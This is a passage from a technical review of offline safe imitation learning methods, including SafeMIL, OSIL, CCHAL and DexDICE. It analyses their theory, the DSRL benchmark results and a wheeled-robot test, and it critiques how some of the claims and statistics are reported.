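Burnwal and colleagues used recordings from DSRL for six tasks. In three of them, a simulated robot must move fast without breaking a speed limit. In the other three, a point robot must circle an area, reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. They kept only trajectories with high rewards, labelled the quarter with the lowest costs safe and the quarter with the highest costs unsafe, and discarded the rest. The learner received 50 unsafe trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some unsafe.

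The table gives averages over five random seeds. A return of 1 matches that of a reference policy trained with COptiDICE on the true rewards and costs, and the cost shown is the excess over that policy's cost. The ranking method learns a reward that scores unlabelled segments higher than unsafe ones, then uses it to weight each step in cloning.

| Task | Cloning: return / excess cost | Ranking: return / excess cost | SafeDICE: return / excess cost | SafeMIL: return / excess cost |
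|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 0.97 / 14.7 | 0.96 / 9.3 | 0.97 / 6.9 | 0.99 / 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.87 / 89.8 | 0.80 / 60.4 | 0.88 / 142.6 | 0.87 / 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 1.00 / 38.5 | 0.99 / 25.7 | 1.01 / 41.0 | 0.95 / 0.9 |
| Point, circle | 1.08 / 83.4 | 0.88 / 4.8 | 1.04 / 65.4 | 0.94 / 39.2 |
| Point, goal | 1.70 / 10.3 | 1.59 / 11.0 | 1.75 / 11.1 | 1.46 / 5.6 |
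| Point, button | 1.02 / −10.7 | 0.90 / −15.1 | 1.08 / −11.1 | 0.95 / −10.3 |

SafeMIL clearly did best on the speed-limit tasks, where it lost little or no return. Its navigation results were mixed. It had the lowest cost on the goal task, but a far higher cost than the simpler ranking method on the circle task. On the button task it was no safer than plain cloning, and the average cost of its worst 20% of runs was the highest of any method. Unsafe speed is probably easier to learn to detect because speed appears directly in the robot's readings, while in the navigation tasks the network must infer from the robot's surroundings which steps touch a hazard.

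Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best alternative. This is a ratio of excess costs, which can be much larger than the ratio of actual costs. If the reference policy had a cost of 30 on the goal task, SafeMIL's cost would be 35.6, only 12% lower than plain cloning's 40.3. The reference policy may not be safe, since every method, including cloning of the mixed data, had a lower cost than it did on the button task.

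The evidence for using bags is weaker than the main results suggest. With one segment per bag, SafeMIL's loss makes the same kind of comparison as the ranking method. Increasing the bag size from 1 to 128 lowered the cost on Swimmer but made little difference on the goal task. SafeMIL's gains over ranking could therefore come partly from how it weights trajectories in cloning.

### OSIL: replacing the unknown reward

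SafeMIL's test data contained only clearly safe and clearly unsafe runs, whereas ordinary driving has many cases in between. *OSIL* allows the unlabelled trajectories to have any cost but, like SafeMIL, assumes that they have high returns.

The goal is to maximise reward under a cost limit, although the learner sees neither rewards nor costs. Let $\pi_U$ be the policy that produced the unlabelled data. The method replaces the unknown reward $J_r(\pi)$ with a lower bound,

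$$J_r(\pi)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi_U)-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\max_s\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_U(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action under the new policy. In the proof, the new policy's expected loss at each step from acting differently from $\pi_U$ is at most $2\varepsilon$ times the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, and that distance is at most the square root of the KL divergence. Summing the losses over a discounted run gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

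The learner can raise this bound by staying close to $\pi_U$. Checking the divergence in every state is impractical, so *OSIL* averages it over the recorded states, which leaves the ordinary cloning loss $-\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(a|s)]$. Copying can therefore stand in for maximising reward, but the high-return assumption is necessary because staying close to a low-return policy guarantees only a low return.

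The bound is a weak guarantee. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, so no policy can earn more than 100. A divergence of 0.01 allows a loss of 20, and a divergence of 0.25 allows a loss of 100. Averaging also permits large errors in rarely visited states. The paper argues that the learner will seldom reach them, but a safer policy may visit states that the original drivers did not.

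### OSIL's cost model and penalty

The cost model first turns each step into a list of numbers, then converts that list into a cost between 0 and 1. Training uses two losses on five-step segments:

- A preference loss gives segments from unsafe trajectories higher total costs than unlabelled segments. It has the same form as SafeMIL's loss with one segment per bag. Some comparisons are wrong, since unlabelled segments can be dangerous too.
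- A contrastive loss makes steps from the same segment look similar to the model. The steps just before a collision therefore tend to share its cost. This is useful if they led to the collision, but it also makes the exact location of the danger less clear.

A separate network, $Q_{\hat c}(s,a)$, estimates the total learned cost that will follow an action. The policy then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\hat c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big],$$

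where the first term is cloning and the second penalises future cost from the start of a run. The penalty weight adapts during training:

$$\lambda=\frac{\lambda_0}{\text{average of }\exp\!\big(Q_{\hat c}(s_0,a_0)-Q_{\hat c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big)}.$$

$\lambda$ is about $2.7\lambda_0$ if the expected cost of the policy's actions is 1 higher than that of the recorded actions $a_0$, and about $0.37\lambda_0$ if it is 1 lower.

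*OSIL* derives this from a Lagrangian, but the cost limit $b$ no longer appears. Unlike LGAIL's multiplier, the penalty depends on how the policy compares with the recorded drivers, as in CCIL. A policy that exactly copies the 70/30 pool has a cost of 25 and $\lambda=\lambda_0$. The penalty still pushes the cost down, but nothing makes it stop at 15. The result depends on $\lambda_0$, which the researchers set to 0.01 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.005 for navigation. On the circle task, OSIL was sensitive to this choice, although the adaptive penalty produced low costs more consistently than a fixed one.

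### OSIL's results

The experiments used the same six tasks, again with five seeds. The unlabelled set now included every trajectory with more than half the total reward, whatever its cost, which gave 673 trajectories on the circle task. The 50 unsafe trajectories came from the 30% with the highest costs. On the goal task, the unsafe trajectories had an average cost of 84, compared with 39 for the unlabelled set.

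OSIL's safety was close to that of CDT, which received the true rewards and costs. Across the six tasks, OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better on normalised cost than the best alternative, with a competitive return. Most methods reached a low cost on Walker2d. SafeDICE generally did little better than plain cloning, and *OSIL* suggests that runs with intermediate costs may be the reason. The experiments did not include SafeMIL, so there is no direct comparison between it and OSIL.

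Removing the contrastive loss raised the average cost across tasks, though not on Swimmer. On the circle task, OSIL got gradually worse as the researchers cut the unsafe set from 50 trajectories to 20, 10 and 5, but it still outperformed the alternatives. It also outperformed them when 20% of the "unsafe" trajectories were drawn at random from the unlabelled set. Tolerating mislabelled trajectories matters because people who file complaints and accident reports will sometimes blame the wrong driver.

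### Learning the wrong difference

A cost network can learn what distinguishes the unsafe demonstrators without learning what made them dangerous. Suppose the reckless drivers in the 70/30 pool spend 55% of their time in the left lane and the careful drivers spend 45% there, though the lane has nothing to do with danger. With large bags, SafeMIL's best cost function still gives every step in the left lane a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, a careful driver who always keeps left has a learned cost of 1,000, while a reckless driver who always keeps right has a cost of 60.

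OSIL's comparisons of single segments would give the left lane a smaller cost, but a small cost on hundreds of steps can still add up to more than a large cost on 60 steps. More recordings of the same drivers would make the false pattern clearer.

OSIL's data contain such a difference, since the unsafe runs earned more reward on average than the unlabelled ones on all six tasks. The model can therefore lower its loss by assigning a cost to whatever earns reward, such as moving quickly towards a goal. This may be why OSIL earned less reward on the goal and button tasks than a version that used the true costs.

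The researchers also tested the circle and goal tasks using unsafe runs with low rewards, and included low-reward runs in the unlabelled set. No method learned a safe policy. *OSIL* explains that a robot can earn a low reward in many ways, including standing still and going in circles, and 50 examples can't cover them all. The paper also warns about gaps in the labelled unsafe behaviour, which are a problem for SafeDICE too.

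Better-matched examples could help. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) ranks failed demonstrations by how much the response of a model's attention mechanism differs between them and successful ones. A model can learn the small differences that matter from failures that resemble successes, while more distant failures may mainly reflect a different environment or overall path. For a traffic log, this suggests comparing a near-collision with safe trips through the same junction at the same time of day.

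### CHALIDE and CCHAL

CHALIDE trains a policy to avoid a failed run's behavior only where the run went wrong. To find that point, it groups parts of trajectories into strategies and identifies when the failed run stops following the strategies of good runs. It also requires the learned reward to rank the strategies in a consistent order. Islam describes CHALIDE in the background chapter of a 2026 thesis, but the thesis's experiments evaluate a related method, CCHAL, so they give no direct evidence about CHALIDE.

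CCHAL (critical contrast hierarchical apprenticeship learning) gives each decision a weight made of two parts. One spreads the trajectory's quality rating over its decisions, so that similar actions in similar states get similar credit. The other measures how differently good and bad demonstrators act in that state. For each recorded state, the program finds the 15 most similar states in successful runs and the 15 most similar in failed runs, then compares the actions chosen there. If the actions are similar, the decision gets little weight.

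The policy learns only from the successful runs. Failed runs affect the weights and help train a reward function to score successful runs higher. In the medical data, CCHAL compares patients who started at a similar risk of septic shock. Without this matching, the normal treatment of very sick patients could look like the cause of their decline.

Islam tested how well CCHAL predicted clinicians' decisions in three hospital datasets and students' choices in a tutoring program. The Jaccard score measures the overlap between predicted and actual decisions, where 1 is a perfect match. THEMES is an earlier method without CCHAL's additions.

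| Dataset | THEMES | CCHAL | CCHAL without failed runs in reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCHS hospitals | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.468 |
| Mayo Clinic | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.540 |
| MIMIC-III intensive care | 0.883 | 0.890 | 0.776 |
| Tutoring program | 0.617 | 0.633 | 0.623 |

CCHAL scored highest on all four datasets, although its lead on MIMIC-III was tiny. Removing the failed runs from reward learning lowered the hospital scores sharply, to well below those of THEMES, which has none of CCHAL's additions. Removing either part of the decision weight had nearly the same effect. If each addition helped on its own, a version with two of them should not do so much worse than THEMES. These tests therefore don't show how much the failed runs contribute.

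The scores also measure agreement with recorded decisions, not safety. In one case, CCHAL recommended treatment about seven hours before the clinician gave it. Islam presents this as a prompt response to early warning signs, but we can't tell from the records whether earlier treatment would have helped the patient.

### A limit on a learned cost

A cost model that ranks behaviour correctly still does not supply a usable cost limit. The losses in SafeMIL and OSIL depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 0.05 to the cost of every step leaves that difference unchanged, but it adds 50 to the undiscounted total of a 1,000-step run. A limit of 15 on the learned cost could therefore be impossible to meet, or could allow far more unsafe behaviour than a limit of 15 on the true cost.

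The limit can also fail where the model has too little training data. Suppose a robot can take a route with a true cost of 10 or another with a true cost of 60. If no labelled unsafe run used the second route, the model might give it a cost of only 5. A policy that minimises learned cost would choose the second route and appear to be well within the limit. OSIL is more exposed to this problem than SafeMIL because it searches for actions with low predicted costs, including actions outside the data, though its cloning term restrains this search. SafeMIL only changes the weights on recorded trajectories.

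*OSIL* tests how much is lost by learning the cost by replacing the learned cost with the true one. The results hardly changed on the speed-limit tasks, but the true cost produced a better policy on the circle task. On the goal and button tasks, both costs led to low-cost policies, but those trained with the learned cost earned less reward.

They then compared the learned and true total costs of the recorded trajectories. The totals agreed well on Walker2d, Ant and the circle task, and partly on the other three. But on the circle task, replacing the learned cost with the true cost still improved the policy, so comparing totals is not enough. Two cost functions can agree on a trajectory's total while assigning the cost to different steps, and a policy that chooses actions one at a time depends on the cost of each step.

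## DexDICE: combining safe but slow with fast but unsafe demonstrations

SafeMIL and OSIL learn a cost from unsafe trajectories, and that cost can be wrong in states those trajectories never reached. DexDICE, which Seo and colleagues published in November 2026, uses examples of safe behaviour instead. It starts from two small sets of demonstrations: a safe set from demonstrators who followed the safety rules but may have been slow, and a fast set from demonstrators who did the task well but may have broken the rules. A large unlabelled set shows how the environment behaves elsewhere. The method is fully offline and uses no reward or cost labels.

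Asking an operator for careful demonstrations and then for fast ones is often easier than asking for demonstrations that are both. Keeping the two sets separate also helps when the rules change. For example, if a city lowers its speed limit, only the safe set needs replacing.

Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Safe CoR*, had already split demonstrations into safe but slow and fast but unsafe. Their learner practises in the environment and observes the true reward and cost, whereas DexDICE learns without practice or the true costs. They reuse MixGAIL's constraint reward to measure whether a state is closer to the fast expert's states or the safe expert's. They add this score to the reward with a weight of 0.1, which draws the learner towards the fast expert, and to the cost with a weight of 0.01, which tightens the safety limit as the learner approaches that expert. On a Safety Gym goal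 task, this reduced violations during training for all five algorithms they tried, in one case from about 31,000 to 22,000.

### Matching the safe set or staying inside it

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle by a wide detour, by a direct route that leaves enough room, or by a route that almost touches it. Each choice counts as a single step, so the flow constraint plays no part. One way to combine the two sets is to minimise

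$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_F)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_S),$$

where $\rho_F$ and $\rho_S$ are the normalised occupancy measures of the fast and safe demonstrators. This is the approach of Kim and colleagues' DemoDICE, with the safe set in place of the unlabelled one. The alternative is a support constraint. The support of $\rho_S$ is the set of state-action pairs that the safe demonstrators visit at all, and the policy may go anywhere inside it, as often as it likes.

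| Route | Safe demonstrators | Fast demonstrators | Matching both sets, $\alpha=1$ | Support constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 80% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Direct, with enough room | 20% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Almost touching | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Both solutions avoid the dangerous route. The matching solution takes the detour half the time because the safe demonstrators favored it. Under the support constraint, the robot takes the direct route four times as often as the detour, as the fast demonstrators did.

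Lowering $\alpha$ makes the policy copy less of the slowness, but it also leaves little protection against the dangerous route. At $\alpha=0.1$, the matching solution takes the detour only 24% of the time, and it avoids the dangerous route only because $\rho_S$ is exactly zero there. A trained discriminator rarely gives an exact zero. If it estimated the ratio $\rho_S/\rho_U$ at 0.001, where $\rho_U$ is the unlabelled distribution, a step on that route would still get about half the weight of an otherwise identical step with a ratio of 1.

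Seo and colleagues compared the two constraints in a small grid world, where they could solve both problems exactly. The support constraint kept the return high and the cost low even when the safe demonstrators performed poorly. With the matching constraint, the return fell as those demonstrators got worse, even though the researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100.

Support constraints predate DexDICE, but they usually serve another purpose. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) defines one for offline reinforcement learning that lets the learned policy take an action only if the policy that produced the data sometimes takes it. This keeps the learner away from actions whose value it can't estimate. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) approximates this constraint by reweighting the recorded actions, so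 that the policy can depart further from the data in some states than in others. RelaxDICE, from Yu and colleagues, loosened DICE imitation in a similar way. All of these methods keep the policy near the whole dataset, including any unsafe demonstrations, whereas DexDICE bases its support constraint on the safe demonstrations alone.

### The safety term in the weight

DexDICE solves

$$\min_{\rho\ge0}\;\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_F)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\mathbb 1_S(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)=1$$

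and the Bellman flow constraint. The indicator $\mathbb 1_S$ is 1 inside the safe support and 0 outside. Since $\rho$ sums to 1, the condition holds only if every visit falls inside.

The derivation then follows SafeDICE's, with one more multiplier, $\lambda$, for the safety condition. It gives each unlabelled step the weight $w=e^{A-1}$, where

$$A(s,a)=\log\frac{\rho_F(s,a)}{\rho_U(s,a)}+\lambda\,\mathbb 1_S(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

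The first term favours steps typical of the fast demonstrators. The second multiplies a step's weight by $e^\lambda$ if the step is inside the safe support. The terms in $\nu$ enforce the flow constraint as before, and weighted behavioural cloning produces the policy.

This multiplier behaves differently from LGAIL's. If the weights are normalised, the gradient step on $\lambda$ is proportional to the share of the weighted data outside the safe support. That share can't be negative, so $\lambda$ keeps rising, but more and more slowly. In the example with three routes, the dangerous one keeps a share of $1/(1+e^\lambda)$, which is 0.7% at $\lambda=5$. This share reaches zero only as $\lambda\to\infty$, so the program only approximates a hard boundary, even before cloning.

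### Estimating the safe support

Two discriminators supply the ratios $\rho_F/\rho_U$ and $\rho_S/\rho_U$. From the second ratio, the program has to decide which pairs are inside the support.

Ideally it would compare safe behaviour with unsafe behaviour, but nobody has labelled any unsafe data. Seo and colleagues treat the unlabelled set as a mixture, $\rho_U=\eta\rho_S+(1-\eta)\rho_N$, which rearranges to

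$$\frac{\rho_N}{\rho_S}=\frac{1}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\rho_U}{\rho_S}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The left side rises with $\rho_U/\rho_S$ for any share $\eta$. Ranking pairs by $\rho_S/\rho_U$ therefore gives the same order as ranking them by $\rho_S/\rho_N$, so DexDICE does not need $\eta$, which SafeDICE has trouble estimating.

The user chooses $\kappa$, and the program sets the threshold at the $\kappa$-quantile of the ratios in the safe set. It accepts any pair whose ratio is at least that high. At the benchmark's setting of $\kappa=0.01$, it rejects fewer than 1% of the safe pairs, or at most 99 out of 10,000. This limits how many safe pairs are rejected, but the number of unsafe pairs accepted still depends on the discriminator.

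The cut-off also makes the method depend on frequency again. It rejects pairs that are rare in the safe set compared with the unlabelled set, including a careful driver's few brisk manoeuvres. If the safe demonstrators had taken the direct route past the obstacle in only 0.5% of their steps, a threshold at 1% could rule it out, and the robot would take the detour again. The mixture formula has a related weakness, because it counts anything unlike the safe set as unsafe, including safe driving in a different style.

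### The zero-visitation theorem

Seo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy confined to the estimated support never visits an unsafe pair. They assume that:

- every pair the safe demonstrators visit really is safe;
- the $n$ pairs that set the threshold are independent draws from $\rho_S$;
- the discriminator's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal output everywhere, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$;
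- the policy visits no pair more often than a fixed multiple of its frequency in the unlabelled data;
- the ideal output exceeds a margin $\mu$ on all but a share $\kappa_0$ of safe pairs, and $\mu>2\varepsilon$.

The user must also choose

$$\kappa>\kappa_0+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof is simple. On an unsafe pair, $\rho_S$ is zero, so the ideal discriminator outputs zero and the learned one outputs at most $\varepsilon$. The condition on $\kappa$ puts the threshold at $\mu-\varepsilon$ or higher, which is above $\varepsilon$, so every unsafe pair falls below it. The discriminator only has to be accurate enough everywhere to separate the two groups.

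The benchmark setting doesn't appear to satisfy this condition. Ten safe trajectories of 1,000 steps give $n=10{,}000$, which makes the square root 0.0136 at 95% confidence. So $\kappa=0.01$ is too small even if $\kappa_0$ is zero. Satisfying the condition with $\kappa=0.01$ would require more than 18,000 independent pairs, and neighbouring steps of one trajectory are far from independent. The bound in the proof is loose for such small shares, so a sharper proof might give a weaker condition.

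The accuracy assumption is harder to defend. If it held, the discriminator would separate safe from unsafe pairs almost perfectly. On 11 tasks, its AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, far from the accuracy the theorem requires, though some of the shortfall may come from safe steps in runs that count as unsafe. Comparing the safe set with unlabelled data still seems sound, because DexDICE's discriminator beat four standard methods of detecting unfamiliar data on nine of these tasks.

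### Why the deployed policy is outside the guarantee

Weighted cloning trains a Gaussian policy, which outputs a preferred action and a spread around it. A Gaussian gives every action some probability density, so training cannot confine the policy to the safe support. The preferred action can also be wrong. If the data contain safe swerves to the left and right of a post, their average may steer into the post.

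On six tasks, 15% of the trained policy's actions fell outside the estimated support. Seo and colleagues tried correcting these actions during the run with a filter, which moves the proposed action in the direction that most raises the safe discriminator's output until the action is inside the support or the search budget runs out. This reduced the share of actions outside the support to 0.9%. The average return fell from 0.650 to 0.623, and the average cost fell from 0.450 to 0.357, against a cost limit of 1. The filter can still fail if the robot reaches a state where no action is inside the support.

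Results on individual tasks suggest that leaving the estimated support is a poor measure of danger. On HalfCheetah, 38% of actions were outside the support, the most of any task. The filter removed nearly all of them, but the cost only fell from 0.26 to 0.25. On Hopper, where 20% were outside, the cost fell from 0.67 to 0.30.

### Results on 38 tasks

Seo and colleagues relabelled DSRL because no benchmark with two kinds of expert existed. A trajectory counts as safe if its total cost is under the task's limit, which is 20, 40 or 80. It counts as high-performing if its return is above the 90th percentile of the safe trajectories' returns, whatever its cost. Each method received ten trajectories of each kind, plus the whole dataset as the unlabelled set. DexDICE used $\kappa=0.01$ throughout.

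Two baselines, DemoDICE-S and DemoDICE-U, replace the support constraint with matching to the safe set, at $\alpha=0.1$. DemoDICE-S clones its policy from the safe trajectories only, and DemoDICE-U from the whole unlabelled set. The discriminators estimated the reward and cost labels for CDT and TraC. The last column counts the tasks on which each method had the highest return, or nearly tied for it, among the methods within the limit.

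| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: return / cost | BulletSafetyGym: return / cost | MetaDrive: return / cost | Tasks within the limit | Best safe method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the fast set | 0.46 / 1.99 | 0.57 / 1.47 | 0.76 / 1.68 | 5 | 1 |
| DemoDICE-U | 0.47 / 1.84 | 0.63 / 1.41 | 0.71 / 1.79 | 12 | 5 |
| CDT, estimated labels | 0.43 / 1.46 | 0.44 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 20 | 8 |
| TraC, estimated labels | 0.19 / 0.86 | 0.35 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 29 | 9 |
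| DemoDICE-S | 0.27 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 1.02 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 32 | 9 |
| DexDICE | 0.37 / 0.71 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.69 | 31 | 19 |

DexDICE met the limit on 31 tasks and was the best safe method on 19. DemoDICE-S met it on 32, so DexDICE's advantage is in return, not safety. Seo and colleagues attribute the gap in return to DemoDICE-S matching a slow expert. That is probably part of the reason, but DemoDICE-S also had just ten trajectories to clone from, while DexDICE could draw on the whole dataset. DemoDICE-U doesn't have that disadvantage and gets a far higher return, though at nearly twice the limit on two of the three groups. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the calculation for a ratio of 0.001 would predict this. A sweep over $\alpha$ on these tasks would have made the comparison fairer.

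MetaDrive shows the trade-off most clearly. DexDICE stayed within the cost limit on 7 of its 9 tasks, while DemoDICE-S, CDT and TraC did so on all 9. The CDT and TraC policies had a return of 0.23 and a cost of 0.04, so they probably stayed safe by not driving very far. DexDICE drove further, but its cost was 1.76 times the limit on one of the two tasks it failed.

It also failed on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and one BulletSafetyGym task. The worst result was on a task in which a car drives in circles, where the cost was twice the limit. Choosing the best of six values of $\kappa$ for each task would have brought the total to 36 out of 38. On the MetaDrive task with a cost of 1.76, this lowered the cost to 0.85 with no loss of return. But finding those values required running the policies in the simulator.

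### Methods that receive other information

Seo and colleagues also ran several methods with the data those methods were designed for, or something close to it. SafeDICE's failures on 20 of the 38 tasks come from this comparison. It had only unsafe demonstrations to avoid and no safe ones to learn from, which is a different and arguably harder problem. Its unsafe set contained trajectories over the cost limit, some presumably only just over, whereas Jang and colleagues had tested it with data from two clearly different policies. The set-up is also somewhat unclear, because the results table lists SafeDICE's inputs as the unsafe and high-performing sets, although the method requires an unlabelled set. The 20 failures show that SafeDICE did badly on this benchmark, but little about how it would compare with DexDICE on equal terms.

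True costs did not guarantee safety either. With full access to rewards and costs, COptiDICE still broke the limit on 19 tasks and CDT on 18. The safest method was FISOR, which uses recorded costs to learn from which states it is still possible to stay safe. It met the limit on 34 tasks and its imitation version on 35, though Seo and colleagues note that both gave up a good deal of return. Given estimated costs instead of true ones, the imitation version met the limit on only 4 tasks, so most of its safety came from the true cost labels. FISOR looks like the safer choice unless cost can't be measured, which is the case DexDICE is meant for.

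### How much data, and how good

For closer control, the researchers built new datasets on six tasks from four kinds of policy, each either safe or unsafe and either strong or mediocre. The safe set contained safe runs from both strong and mediocre policies. The fast set contained runs from strong policies, both safe and unsafe, and the unlabelled set had 2,000 runs of all four kinds.

They first varied the size of one set from 2 to 20 trajectories while holding the other at 10. Averaged over the six tasks, DexDICE stayed within the limit and earned the most reward among the safe methods, except when it had only two safe trajectories, which are too few to show where the safe region ends. They then used 20 trajectories in each set and varied the share that was both safe and strong from 5% to 95% in one set while holding it at 50% in the other. Most baselines got much worse as this share fell,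 but DexDICE kept performing well until only 5% of the fast set was safe.

At the low end of the range, only 5% of the 20 trajectories in the safe set, a single run, were also high-performing. DexDICE did well with that, but the unlabelled set contained more runs that were both safe and high-performing. The relabelled DSRL data are similar, since a tenth of the safe trajectories are high-performing by construction. None of these tests measures whether the method can assemble good behaviour that no demonstrator showed.

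One further experiment, on six tasks, comes closer by raising the return threshold for the fast set above the return of every safe trajectory, so that all the fast trajectories broke the cost limit. Whole trajectories in the two sets didn't overlap, but enough of their steps did for DexDICE to meet the limit on four of the six tasks. On the other two, the cost rose to 1.56 and 1.81.

### When the two sets barely overlap

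The optimisation needs at least one policy that stays inside both supports from start to finish. If fast drivers always take the motorway and careful drivers always take the back roads, the two sets of demonstrations overlap only at the start and end of the trip. Every policy inside the safe support then has an infinite KL divergence from the fast demonstrators, and the problem has no finite solution. Seo and colleagues say the method collapses to imitating the safe set in this case. In practice the discriminators still output finite ratios, so the program would produce a policy with no sign that the problem had no finite solution.

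Some of the benchmark tasks are close to this case. On PointCircle1, where a simple robot circles an area, only 3% of the high-performing trajectories were safe. DexDICE met the cost limit there, but its return was 0.27. Cloning the fast set gave a return of 0.75 but exceeded the limit more than fourfold. On the two car-circling tasks, 4% and 6% of the high-performing trajectories were safe, and no tested $\kappa$ brought the cost under the limit.

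Small overlap isn't the whole explanation, though. With the true labels, CDT reached a return of 0.57 on PointCircle1 within the cost limit, so the data did contain better safe behaviour. Stronger regularisation of the safe discriminator, introduced to prepare for the action filter, also raised DexDICE's return there to 0.52 at a cost of 0.70. This change almost doubled the return without altering the demonstrations, so it is hard to tell whether the demonstrations overlap too little or the boundary was badly estimated.

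### The robot test

In the wheeled-robot test, the operator recorded 114 episodes with a joystick. Ten aggressive ones formed the fast set, ten careful ones formed the safe set, and the other 94 completed the unlabelled set. The researchers checked every policy in a calibrated simulator and then gave each method ten trials on the real robot. A time step counted as a violation if the nearest obstacle was less than 0.65 metres away, a threshold only a few centimetres larger than the robot's radius.

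| Method | Trials that reached the goal | Time steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the careful runs | 8 of 10 | 3.81% |
| Cloning steps inside the estimated support | 6 of 10 | 6.38% |
| FISOR-IL, estimated costs | 8 of 10 | 4.89% |
| DemoDICE-U | 8 of 10 | 0.69% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 0% |

Cloning only the careful runs was far from the safest option, probably because ten demonstrations cover little of the arena.

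DexDICE did best, but ten trials can't establish by how much. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives standard 95% intervals for the true success rate of 72% to 100% after ten successes in ten trials, and 49% to 94% after eight. If DexDICE and DemoDICE-U were equally reliable and their 20 trials included two failures, both failures would be DemoDICE-U's about 24% of the time. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. It adds that trials may be correlated if they share a set-up or an operator, and these trials shared both.

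The difference in violations is also small in absolute terms. The robot makes ten decisions a second, so 0.69% of a 16-second run is about one time step. The gap between these two methods and the other three is much larger and more convincing.

DexDICE also used $\kappa=0.2$ here instead of 0.01, so it could reject up to a fifth of the safe pairs, which gave a much tighter boundary. This may have been sensible on hardware, where a collision is expensive. But the robot result doesn't confirm the claim from the benchmark experiments that one fixed setting works everywhere, and a new user would have to decide which of the two values to start from.

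### A safe set that is not entirely safe

All of this depends on the safe demonstrations being safe at every step. The theorem explicitly assumes this, and Seo and colleagues show that the support constraint amounts to a cost limit of zero. Their benchmark doesn't meet the assumption, because its "safe" trajectories can include dozens of unsafe steps.

A support constraint is more vulnerable to such steps than matching is. In the 70/30 pool, 1% of the steps in the safe runs are unsafe, compared with 6% in the others. Suppose the safe runs form the safe set and the others form the fast set. DexDICE can go faster than a slow expert because it does not limit how often the policy takes steps within the expert's support. If the estimated support includes the unsafe steps, the policy can take those more often too. It could then copy the fast demonstrators exactly, at a cost of 60 against a limit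 of 15. Matching both sets at $\alpha=1$ would reduce the cost to about 25, which is still over the limit.

Only the threshold $\kappa$ can keep the unsafe steps out. They have a lower ratio than safe steps here because they are more common in the pool than in the safe set. With an ideal discriminator, setting $\kappa$ to 0.01 would let them in, but setting it slightly higher would reject them all. This probably explains why DexDICE stayed within the limit on most benchmark tasks with an imperfect safe set. It also means the right $\kappa$ depends on how contaminated the safe set is, which the user doesn't know.

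The researchers tested contamination directly on PointCircle1 by replacing some of the safe trajectories with unsafe ones. DexDICE and DemoDICE-S kept a high return and a low cost at moderate levels of corruption, while most other methods got much worse. That test used 200 trajectories in each set, whereas the main benchmark used ten. With only ten, a single mislabelled trajectory would make up a tenth of the safe set, and a threshold that rejects fewer than 1% of the pairs could not remove it.
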